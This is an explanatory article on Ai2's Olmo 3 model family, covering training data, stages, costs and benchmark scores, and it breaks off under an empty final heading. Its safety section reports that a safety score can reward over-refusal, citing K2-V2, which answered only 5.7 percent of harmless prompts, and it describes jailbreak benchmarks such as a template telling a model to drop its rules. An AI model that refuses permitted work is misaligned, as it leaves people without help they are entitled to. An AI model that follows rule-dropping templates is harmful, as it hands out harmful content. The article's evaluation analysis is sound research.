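# Ai2's Olmo 3 Release and Its Full Model Flow

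## What was released, and which part serves which purpose

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Ai2 released it on 20 November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. An update, Olmo 3.1, followed on 12 December.

The series began with Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ai2 planned to follow it with a first OLMo model in early 2024, as The Decoder reported in *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*. OLMo 2 came out in November 2024, and its 32-billion-parameter version in March 2025. Ai2 (2025) calls that version the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models. After Olmo 3, Ai2 added the Olmo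 Hybrid family on Hugging Face, the site where it hosts its models and datasets.

### The basic terms

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. "7B" and "32B" give the number of parameters in billions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training.

The first and longest phase of training produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer users. For Olmo 3, this phase has three stages: pretraining on trillions of tokens, a short midtraining on better and more specialised data, and a long-context stage that extends the model's inputs to about 65,000 tokens.

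Post-training turns the base model into one that reasons, chats or uses tools. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it generates its own answers and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a set of tests for code.

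Anyone can download the final parameters of an open-weight model, but its developer does not release the training data. One example is Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba, which did not release the base model either. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Olmo 3 is fully open, as are Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative.

The difference matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where researchers mostly test new methods on open-weight models. If a model's hidden midtraining data already contains the test questions, a reward unrelated to correctness can raise the score as much as a true one, and nobody outside the company can check whether the data contains them. Regulated enterprises and research institutions also want assurance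 about what went into training, Noah Smith of Ai2 told VentureBeat (*Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient, open reasoning*).

### The family and its dates

| Model | Size | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | 7B, 32B | 20 November 2025 | Starting point for other people's training |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B, 32B | 20 November 2025 | Maths, code and other problems that need long reasoning |
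| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7B | 20 November 2025 | Chat and tool use, with short answers |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | 20 November 2025 | Research on reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32B | 12 December 2025 | As Olmo 3 Think, after a longer RLVR run |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 32B | 12 December 2025 | As Olmo 3 Instruct, at the larger size |
| Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero (Math, Code) | 7B | 12 December 2025 | Replacement baselines from longer, more stable runs |

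Think models generate a thinking trace, a stretch of reasoning text, before the final answer. Instruct models skip the trace and so respond faster. Most users can choose between them on that basis. Ai2 gives similar advice on its Hugging Face collection page, recommending Think for complex reasoning, Instruct for chat, and Base as a foundation for post-training.

The November release did not include a 32B chat model without thinking traces, so anyone who wanted one had to build it from the base model. Olmo 3.1 added such a model but no new base model. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the November 32B Base as the parent of 3.1 Think, so data and checkpoints from the base stages serve both releases.

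Ai2's launch announcement and the technical report by Ettinger and colleagues are both titled *Olmo 3*, but the announcement has the subtitle "Charting a path through the model flow to lead open-source AI". Ai2 has updated both since launch. The announcement now opens with news of Olmo 3.1, and later versions of the report cover 3.1 throughout and treat 3.1 Think 32B as the flagship. Readers who quote a score for "Olmo 3 Think 32B" should check that it doesn't belong to 3.1 Think 32B.

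### What Ai2 published for each stage

"Model flow" is Ai2's term for the full life cycle of a model, meaning every training stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of code behind it. The base models' data comes in up to three forms. A pool is everything Ai2 cleaned and considered for a stage. A mix is what the model trained on. A sample mix is a small version for experiments.

| Stage | Pool | Mix | Sample mix |
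|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.31T tokens | 5.93T (7B), about 5.5T (32B) | about 150B |
| Midtraining | 2.19T | 100B | 10B |
| Long-context extension | 639B | 50B (7B), 100B (32B) | none |

The pool and the mix differ in composition as well as size, because Ai2 discarded weak text and repeated strong text. Web pages fall from 8.14T tokens in the pretraining pool to 4.51T in the mix, while code from GitHub rises from 137B to 409B, so the average code token appears about three times. Researchers need the pool to design a better mix, and the mix to see what Olmo 3 learned from. For the 32B, they need the separate 5.5T version of the mix, because that model's pretraining stopped earlier than the 7B's.

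The post-training data, which Ai2 calls Dolci, has one set for each combination of model type and method, rather than a split into pools and mixes. The Think SFT set for the 7B holds about 2.27 million examples, the Think DPO set has 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the Think RLVR set has about 105,000 prompts. Instruct and RL-Zero have their own sets. These sets are small enough for one person to search, and they are the obvious place to look when a finished model keeps doing something odd.

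Ai2 released weights from the end of each training stage: pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and RLVR. It also released checkpoints from within the stages, which users of the Hugging Face software can select by adding a label such as "step_300" to the command that loads the model. The end-of-stage checkpoints suit people who want to replace one stage, for example by training Ai2's SFT model on their own preference data. The checkpoints from within stages suit people who study when an ability or a fault appears during training.

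The code is in several repositories. OLMo-core runs base training and SFT, and Open Instruct runs DPO and RLVR. Smaller tools process data (datamap-rs), remove duplicates (duplodocus) and search for test questions in training data (decon). OLMES runs the evaluations and is useful to anyone who wants scores comparable with Ai2's. At launch, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* listed the training logs as "coming soon"; Ettinger and colleagues now list them for both model sizes. The logs' main use is to let a team that reruns a stage compare its loss curve with the original.

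### A choice on a small budget

A doctoral student with one machine of eight H100 GPUs might want to know whether adding medical textbooks during midtraining would make a 7B model better at medical exams.

Pretraining the 7B model from scratch is impractical on eight GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues trained it at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs would need about three years for the pretraining mix, 19 days for the midtraining mix, and a little under two days for the 10B-token sample.

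The student downloads the 7B checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the 10B sample mix. One copy of the model trains on the unchanged sample, and a second trains on a version in which textbooks replace a tenth of the tokens. Both runs together cost about $1,440 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume. Before training, the student should run decon over the textbooks, because they sometimes contain exam questions that would spoil the test. After training, the student scores both models with OLMES. With only one run of each, a one-point gap may well be noise, so repeating the experiment with another random seed would be a better use of money than a larger run.

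This student doesn't need the whole 9T pool, but part of it might help. The web text in Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* is sorted into folders by topic and quality, and a program can stream documents from one folder without downloading the rest. The 150B pretraining sample suits a different project, training very small models from scratch. Ai2's own data experiments went no higher than 1 billion parameters and 100B tokens.

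People with only a laptop can still use the finished models. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists compressed downloads of 4.16 GB for a 7B model and 18.14 GB for a 32B model.

### Licences

The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Ai2 adds on the model cards that the models are intended for research and educational use, in line with its Responsible Use Guidelines. This reads more like advice than a licence term, but a company planning a product should read the guidelines first. 3.1 Think and Ai2's stage checkpoints of 3.1 Instruct carry the same licence.

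The Dolma 3 pool and Ai2's *Dolma 3 Mix (5.5T)* carry the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which lets anyone use and share the collection if they credit it. The license covers the collection as a database and doesn't change the copyright in each web page. The University of Washington's *olmo-mix-1124 Dataset* page says the OLMo 2 data is also subject to the terms of use of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About three quarters of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix comes from the same archive, so a careful user will read those terms too.

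Licences also affected which data Ai2 included. Ai2 found that SwallowMath, an existing set of rewritten maths pages, worked well in midtraining, but it was written by Meta's Llama models, whose licence restricts its use. Ai2 had Qwen3 rewrite the same kind of pages and used those instead. For SFT, it dropped examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. The Dolci sets still include prompts from many earlier collections, so anyone who wants to redistribute a set should read its dataset card.

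### How far "every" goes

Ettinger and colleagues define the model flow as including "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency". This claim holds up well for stages and checkpoints. They supply the footnote it needs for data points, but it is too strong for dependencies.

According to the footnote, the pretraining mixes are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs. They include every document that contributed at least one token, so they contain all the tokens used in training, but the model may have trained on only part of a given document. This hardly affects a researcher who wants to check whether a given text was in the data or to train a comparable model. An exact rerun is harder because it also requires the order of the text in training, which the footnote does not cover.

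Ai2's copy of the pool holds only the web pages and scientific PDFs. The card links to datasets hosted by other organisations for code, maths pages and arXiv papers, and to an older Ai2 dataset for Wikipedia. These linked sources make up about 2 percent of the pool but 10 percent of the mix, because Ai2 repeated most of them heavily. Ai2 also chose between finished checkpoints partly by using "vibe tests", an internal set of questions that is not in the list of released material.

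The larger limit is that other developers' models generated some of the training text, and none of those models has public training data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated thinking traces for midtraining, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into 5.9B tokens of quiz questions. For Think SFT, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B supplied many of the maths and code answers, and DeepSeek R1 supplied the chat and safety answers. Qwen3 32B generated the preferred answers in the Think DPO data, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. GPT-5 produced the web-search examples for Instruct.

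By Ettinger and colleagues' token counts, synthetic text makes up a little over 1 percent of all base training but about 57 percent of the midtraining mix, though outside models did not write all of it. Models wrote nearly every answer in the Think SFT and DPO sets.

This does little to stop others from repeating the training. The generated text is in the published datasets, so a team can rerun SFT without access to GPT-4.1. Rerunning RLVR requires a second model, because Qwen3 32B graded the chat answers during training, but its weights are public.

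To regenerate the synthetic data, anyone can rerun QwQ-32B or Qwen3, and Ai2 published prompts for several of the datasets. The OpenAI models, however, are available only as long as OpenAI offers them, and rerunning them would produce different text anyway. Nobody can test how the results would change if GPT-4.1, for example, had been trained on different data.

Researchers can also trace a behaviour only part of the way to its origin. For example, they can follow a turn of phrase in Olmo 3 Think back to an SFT example, and from there to QwQ-32B, but no further. Ai2 ran into this problem itself when it had to filter out reasoning traces that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Its filters caught the traits that someone had thought to look for. Similarly, Ai2 can delete test questions from its own data, but it cannot find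 out whether the models that wrote the examples had trained on them.

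## Retracing how the models were trained

Ai2 made most of its choices about Olmo 3 by experiment, using small models or short training runs to decide what to train the large models on. Ettinger and colleagues present many of these experiments in the technical report, so readers can check both the choices and the evidence for them.

### Pretraining

Ai2 trained the 7B model for one pass over the full mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. It planned to do the same with the 32B model but stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) had almost reached its planned minimum. About 76 percent of the mix is web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs and 7 percent code. Maths pages, arXiv papers and Wikipedia make up the rest.

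Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut them to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Ai2 then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and had to decide how much of each to use.

To choose the proportion of each topic in the training data, Ai2 trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of topics. Models this small get nearly all hard maths and code questions wrong, so counting right answers can't rank them. Ai2 measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, in bits per byte. This is the negative log-probability of the answer divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better. Ai2 used these results to predict the scores of other mixes, then picked the best mix that did not repeat any source more than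 about four to seven times.

The chosen web mix contains far more science and software text than the web does. In a check with 1B models, it improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte over the web's natural proportions, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse.

Within each topic, Ai2 discarded the worst 40 percent of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A simpler method is to keep everything above a quality cutoff and treat it all alike. On maths, 1B models scored 0.740 bits per byte with graded repetition and between 0.843 and 0.870 with four different cutoffs (lower is better). Graded repetition clearly did better, but this is only indirect evidence that the same mix suits a 32B model.

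### Midtraining and the test of a candidate dataset

Midtraining added only 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the total, but it raised the 7B model's maths average from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code average from 19.8 to 31.9. Maths and code each make up about a fifth of the mix, and web pages a little over a quarter. The rest is quiz questions, thinking traces, instructions and PDFs.

Ai2 needed a way to test candidate datasets for this stage that used little compute. In the standard test, which it calls a microanneal, one copy of a pretrained model trains on 5 billion tokens of the candidate mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. A second copy trains on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both copies get the same amount of extra training, so a difference in their scores should come from the dataset.

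Quiz questions made from Reddit threads raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 22.4 to 21.2. Ai2 used them anyway, because other datasets could supply the maths.

For maths alone, Ai2 tried 25 sources in 80 of these tests and kept five. However, Ettinger and colleagues report the maths gains relative to the model before the test, not a web-only copy, so part of each gain may come from the extra training itself.

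Datasets that did well went into full 100-billion-token runs, in five rounds. Ai2 also put the resulting models through a quick round of SFT to see whether the gains survived. Two deliberately lopsided mixes showed how much the subjects compete:

| Midtraining mix | Maths | Code | Multiple choice, non-science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly maths, code and thinking traces | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| No maths, code or thinking traces | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
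| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

The final mix is a compromise, and a team that only wants a coding model could reasonably choose another. For the 32B model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice with the data in different orders and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. The averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in maths than the two originals.

### Test questions in the training data

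Public datasets often contain benchmark questions, and Ai2 found complete test sets in some of them. Its search tool, decon, samples short token sequences at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up in an index of benchmark questions. When one matches, decon extends the match in both directions until too many sequences fail to match. It gives rare sequences more weight than common ones, uses matching answers and passages as further evidence, and removes the document if the overlap is large enough.

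Ai2 focused decontamination on the midtraining and long-context data because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. A benchmark question in the pretraining mix is therefore not necessarily evidence of a fault in decon.

To measure the effect of the leaks, Ai2 ran midtraining once with the cleaned data and once with the original. Cleaning substantially lowered some scores, including those on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension. But the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher on GSM8K, even though all of that test's problems had leaked. The Marin team had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked problems being formatted differently from those in the test.

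The number of leaked questions is thus a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. The paired runs are much better evidence, but Ai2 removed the benchmarks' training questions along with their test questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP. The model therefore lost legitimate practice material as well as leaked answers, and either loss could lower its score.

### Long-context extension

The third stage lengthened the training sequences from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The long texts are mainly scientific PDFs. Ai2 inserted generated exercises into some of them, such as questions about how often a word occurs in a section, because long documents rarely come with tasks that require reading the whole text.

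Only 34 percent of the data is long documents, and the rest comes from the midtraining mix. In a 10-billion-token trial, this ratio lowered scores on ordinary short tasks by 0.8 points, while the reverse ratio lowered them by 2.5.

The extension works, but performance still drops as inputs get longer. On RULER, a test of finding and counting items in long inputs, the 32B base model scores 96.1 at 4,000 tokens and 79.7 at 65,000. Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B open-weight model, scores 88.8 at the longer length. The 32B model's maths average fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during this stage, so the midtraining checkpoint is a better first choice for people who need maths but not long inputs.

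### Think: from imitation to comparison

Think begins with SFT, in which the model goes through the examples twice. Ai2 tested each category of examples by adding up to 100,000 of them to a fixed base of 100,000. Examples with precise instructions, for instance, raised the score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0.

Ai2 took a 7B development model that had finished SFT and trained it further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, but the 7B model's average score fell. Ai2 then used the same answers in DPO, pairing each with an answer from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and training the model to prefer the one from Qwen3 32B.

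| Model | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 |
| 7B development model after SFT | 70.3 |
| After further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 |
| After DPO with both models' answers | 72.9 |

Ai2 calls this approach delta learning. The idea is that a preference pair is useful because of the gap between its two answers, even if the better answer is no longer good enough to imitate. Nathan Lambert (2025), one of the project's technical leads, gives the same intuition in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* and suspects that many early open thinking models lost performance by skipping this step. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that imitation failed because the SFT data already contained better examples than Qwen3 32B's answers.

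The gain was uneven. The score on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school math students, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The experiment also can't show which difference between the two Qwen models mattered, because larger models tend to write both longer and better answers.

Work on the Instruct model also supports the idea, because Ai2 improved the model by making the rejected answers worse. Updating its older preference data with a better judge and stronger models didn't help, with an average score of 55.4 compared with 55.5 for the old data. Including answers from weak models in every set of candidates raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst candidate as the rejected answer raised it to 57.4.

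### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, RLVR, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A maths answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and a response to precise instructions gets 1 only if it meets every constraint. Chat answers can't be checked automatically, so another language model grades them between 0 and 1.

Ai2's method, OlmoRL, is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The comparison gives a number called the advantage:

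advantage = reward for this answer − mean reward for all answers to the prompt

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers.

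If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The prompt then gives no training signal, so OlmoRL drops it and keeps drawing answers to other prompts until the batch is full. Ai2 calls this active sampling, and in a trial on maths it made the training loss much steadier.

The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With four correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5, so division doubles the advantages. With seven correct, it is about 0.33, so division triples them, and the one wrong answer's advantage goes from −0.875 to about −2.65. OlmoRL leaves out this division, which would give extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model.

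Most of the computing goes into writing the answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32B model, Ai2 used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75 percent of their time waiting. Ai2 addressed this partly by updating the model's parameters while it was still writing answers. Together with other engineering changes, this raised generation speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second.

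Ai2 also tested whether DPO was worth keeping alongside reinforcement learning. The 7B model's average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think 32B stopped after 750 steps. In December, Ai2 announced 3.1 Think, which continued that run on the same prompts until it reached 2,300 steps. Ai2 stopped there for lack of computing time, while scores were still rising. The largest gain was on IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that the training did not cover. The score there rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

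### Instruct starts from Think

Ai2 trained Instruct, the chat model, from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than directly from the base model, then put it through its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In a 7B trial, starting from this checkpoint raised the average score after SFT from 44.5 to 47.8. The answers stayed short and contained no leftover thinking traces. An odd habit in Instruct may therefore come from the Think SFT data as well as from Instruct's own training data.

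Ai2 also tried to keep answers short during DPO. The preferred answer in a pair is usually longer, which would teach the model to ramble, so Ai2 removed chat examples whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered maths scores at first, but the model that gave shorter answers did better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that it made better use of the tokens allowed per answer, which were limited to 8,000 for the 7B model.

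### Why RL-Zero exists

RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model. Researchers often compare new methods this way. Leaked test problems cast doubt on such results from open-weight models, but researchers can search Olmo 3's training data for such problems.

For the maths version, Ai2 grouped similar problems from several collections and kept one from each group. It removed problems that matched the base model's training data or the tests, and problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts. This left 13,300 problems.

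Scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly over the first couple of hundred steps, then slowly. The model also solved a larger share of problems at least once in 32 attempts, so the training did more than make it repeat its best existing answers. The results came close to those of DAPO, an earlier project that used the larger Qwen 2.5 32B and about ten times as many steps.

Ai2 then repeated the training with random rewards that had nothing to do with correctness. If the model had memorised the test problems, this could have raised its scores, as it had for some Qwen models. Its scores stayed flat or fell. This is good evidence against the kind of leak that worried researchers, but it doesn't prove that no test problems leaked into the training data, because a model can train on leaked problems without scoring any higher, as GSM8K showed.

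Ai2 also used RL-Zero to compare two early base models, and found that the one with too little reasoning data in midtraining never learned to write longer answers or to go back and check its work. In another run, it trained one model on maths, code, instructions and chat together. The model improved in all four, but less in each than a model trained on that subject alone. Closing that gap is a useful test for new methods.

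### Cost

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32B model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, up to the evaluation of the November Think model. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $2.75 million. The base stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. The extra 21 days of training for 3.1 Think used 224 GPUs, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

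These figures are roughly what another team would pay to repeat the 32B run using Ai2's finished recipe. They exclude the experiments Ai2 ran on models of 7B or smaller to develop the recipe, the training of the 7B models and 3.1 Instruct, salaries, data preparation, and fees for other companies' models. Some of these costs are small. Filtering the web pages, for example, cost about $11,300. The experiments surely cost much more, but Ettinger and colleagues give no total.

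### Scores in late 2025

The table compares the two 32B Think models with Qwen 3 32B and with K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from the LLM360 project.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
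| IFBench (instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 46.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |

Olmo 3.1 Think is ahead in maths and far ahead in following instructions. It scores below both rivals on knowledge and science, and below Qwen in logic and code. Ai2 calls it the strongest fully open thinking model, which is fair for most of these tests but not for GPQA or MMLU. The comparison may also slightly understate K2-V2's ability, because Ai2 limited every model to about 32,000 tokens, while K2-V2's developers allow 128,000.

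Ai2 set four benchmarks aside until release, which helps show whether it tuned its choices for the base models too closely to the tests it used during development. On the development maths tests, Olmo 3 32B scores 61.9, just behind Qwen 2.5 32B at 64.7. On the maths test Ai2 had set aside, Olmo scores 29.6 and Qwen 40.7. In code, the gap grows from about 9 points to about 18. The tests differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove overfitting, but the development scores probably overstate Olmo's ability somewhat.

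Some figures also differ within the technical report. K2-V2 scores 85.3 on IFEval and 57.7 on IFBench in the overview table near the front, but 68.7 and 46.3 in the detailed table for Think. 3.1 Think's GPQA score is 57.5 in one table and 56.7 in the other, which is within the usual variation between runs. The K2-V2 gaps are much too large for that to explain them. 3.1 Think beats K2-V2 on IFEval and IFBench in both tables, but by different margins, so anyone quoting its lead should check the latest version of the report first.

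## Checking the safety tuning and the safety scores

Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 models to refuse harmful requests by including safety prompts in the SFT and DPO data. It reports one "Safety" score per model, from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The scores vary widely within the family. Olmo 3 Think 32B scores 68.8 and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B scores 89.5, although Ai2 trained both on the same three collections of safety prompts.

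### The safety prompts and who answered them

Ai2 had already used the three collections for Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project. CoCoNot is used to teach a model when not to comply. Many of its prompts are harmless, such as questions with a false premise or tasks that a text model can't perform. WildGuardMix combines harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some worded to get around a refusal. WildJailbreak focuses on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a scene in a story. It also includes harmless prompts in the same style, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak.

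| Training set | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Safety total | All prompts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT, 7B | 10,227 | 38,315 | 41,100 | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think SFT, 32B | 9,549 | 36,673 | 40,002 | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Think DPO | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Instruct SFT | 10,957 | 49,373 | 49,965 | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
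| Instruct DPO | 2,203 | 12,037 | 12,431 | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

The reinforcement learning data has no safety category.

The effect of a safety prompt on a model depends on the answer paired with it, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers for Think SFT. Ai2's general filters removed about 1 to 2 percent of each collection. Ai2 also checked answers for correctness in some subjects, for example by running code, but Ettinger and colleagues list no removals from the safety collections at this step. If R1 complied with a harmful request, the example probably stayed in the training data.

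For Think DPO, Ai2 always preferred Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's, without judging which was safer. This works for maths because the larger model is usually right, but Qwen3 32B is easy to jailbreak. It refused only 12.6 percent of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set. If it behaved similarly on the training prompts, many of the preferred answers comply with harmful requests. Anyone can check this by counting such answers in the published data.

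For Instruct, Ai2 replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in the SFT data with new ones from GPT-4.1. In the DPO data, GPT-4.1 judged some of the pairs, while others followed the same rule of preferring the larger model's answer to the smaller model's.

Ai2's trials of different data mixes don't show whether these amounts of safety data were enough, because their averages cover abilities such as maths, coding and chat and include no safety benchmark. In the Think trial, adding safety data raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. In the Instruct trial, it lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, and one coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Leaving safety prompts out of a DPO trial lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0.

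### Personal data and adult sites

Ai2 also screened the academic PDFs for personal data before pretraining. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, read the first page of each document and flagged items such as government ID numbers, login details and sensitive facts about a particular person. A smaller Gemma model then read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document. Ai2 kept types meant for the public, such as conference papers, which give their authors' names and employers on purpose, and dropped types such as bank statements. This removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs, or about 8 million. Personal data deep inside a long document could still get through, because neither model read that far.

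Ai2 removed spam and adult sites by checking web addresses against lists of blocked words. This removed 2.3 billion pages, about 1 percent of the total. Ai2 sorted the remaining pages by topic, and one topic is "Adult Content," so some adult pages were left. Ettinger and colleagues list no search for personal data among the cleaning steps for web pages, which make up most of the pretraining mix.

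### How the safety score works

The score is an average over six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | Harmful requests, for example about cybercrime or misinformation |
| DoAnythingNow | 300 | Harmful requests inside a template that tells the model to drop its rules |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Harmful requests using 13 jailbreak methods |
| WildGuard-Test | 749 | Adversarial prompts, some from real users |
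| WildJailbreak-Test | 2,250 | 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts in the same style |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process |

WildJailbreak has two results, one for refusing the harmful prompts and one for answering the harmless ones. Averaging these two first, and then all six benchmarks, reproduces Ai2's headline scores to within 0.1. For Olmo 3.1 Think:

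WildJailbreak = (71.7 + 92.3) / 2 = 82.0

Safety score = (54.7 + 89.7 + 86.4 + 82.0 + 96.9 + 91.8) / 6 = 83.6

WildGuard, a classifier from the same project as WildGuardMix, grades all six benchmarks by labelling each answer as a refusal or not, or as safe or not. Two of the benchmarks are the test sets of WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, the datasets that supply almost nine tenths of the safety prompts in Think SFT. The score is therefore better evidence about familiar kinds of attack than about new ones. Ai2's standard settings also remove the thinking trace before grading, so harmful text in a trace doesn't count against a Think model, even though users can read it.

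The bigger problem is that the score rewards refusing too much. A model that refused every prompt would be useless, but if the classifier recognised every refusal, the model would get 100 on four benchmarks, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44 on XSTest. Its average of about 82 would put it level with Olmo 3.1 Think and far ahead of Qwen 3 32B.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Qwen 3 32B (thinking) | K2-V2 70B |
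|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 73.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 67.3 | 99.7 |
| DoAnythingNow | 20.2 | 54.7 | 85.2 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger | 73.3 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 60.7 | 91.4 |
| WildGuard-Test | 89.4 | 96.9 | 97.8 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 25.6 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 12.6 | 99.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.7 | 92.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 5.7 |
| XSTest | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.9 |
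| **Safety score** | 68.8 | 83.6 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 88.5 |

K2-V2 comes close to this in practice. Its safety score of 88.5 is the highest of the thinking models in the table, but it answered only 5.7 percent of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. That score is not better than Olmo 3.1 Think's 83.6 in any way most users would care about. When comparing safety scores, it helps to look at the harmless prompts first.

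### The score at each stage

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 (Olmo 3), 83.6 (Olmo 3.1) |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (Olmo 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The average safety score can change little even when its component scores change a lot. During DPO, the 32B Instruct model's average fell by only 3.2 points, but its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 83.5 to 51.5 percent, and the share of harmless ones it answered rose from 86.9 to 99.6 percent. The SFT checkpoint, saved before DPO, is therefore harder to jailbreak but refuses more harmless prompts. A team building a product for children, for example, might prefer to start from it.

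Instruct 7B also scores below its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, which scores 91.1. The older model resisted 92.0 percent of the DoAnythingNow prompts, and the newer one resisted 75.2 percent. At 32B the newer model scores higher, with 89.5 for Olmo 3.1 Instruct and 84.2 for OLMo 2.

### Why Think scored below Instruct

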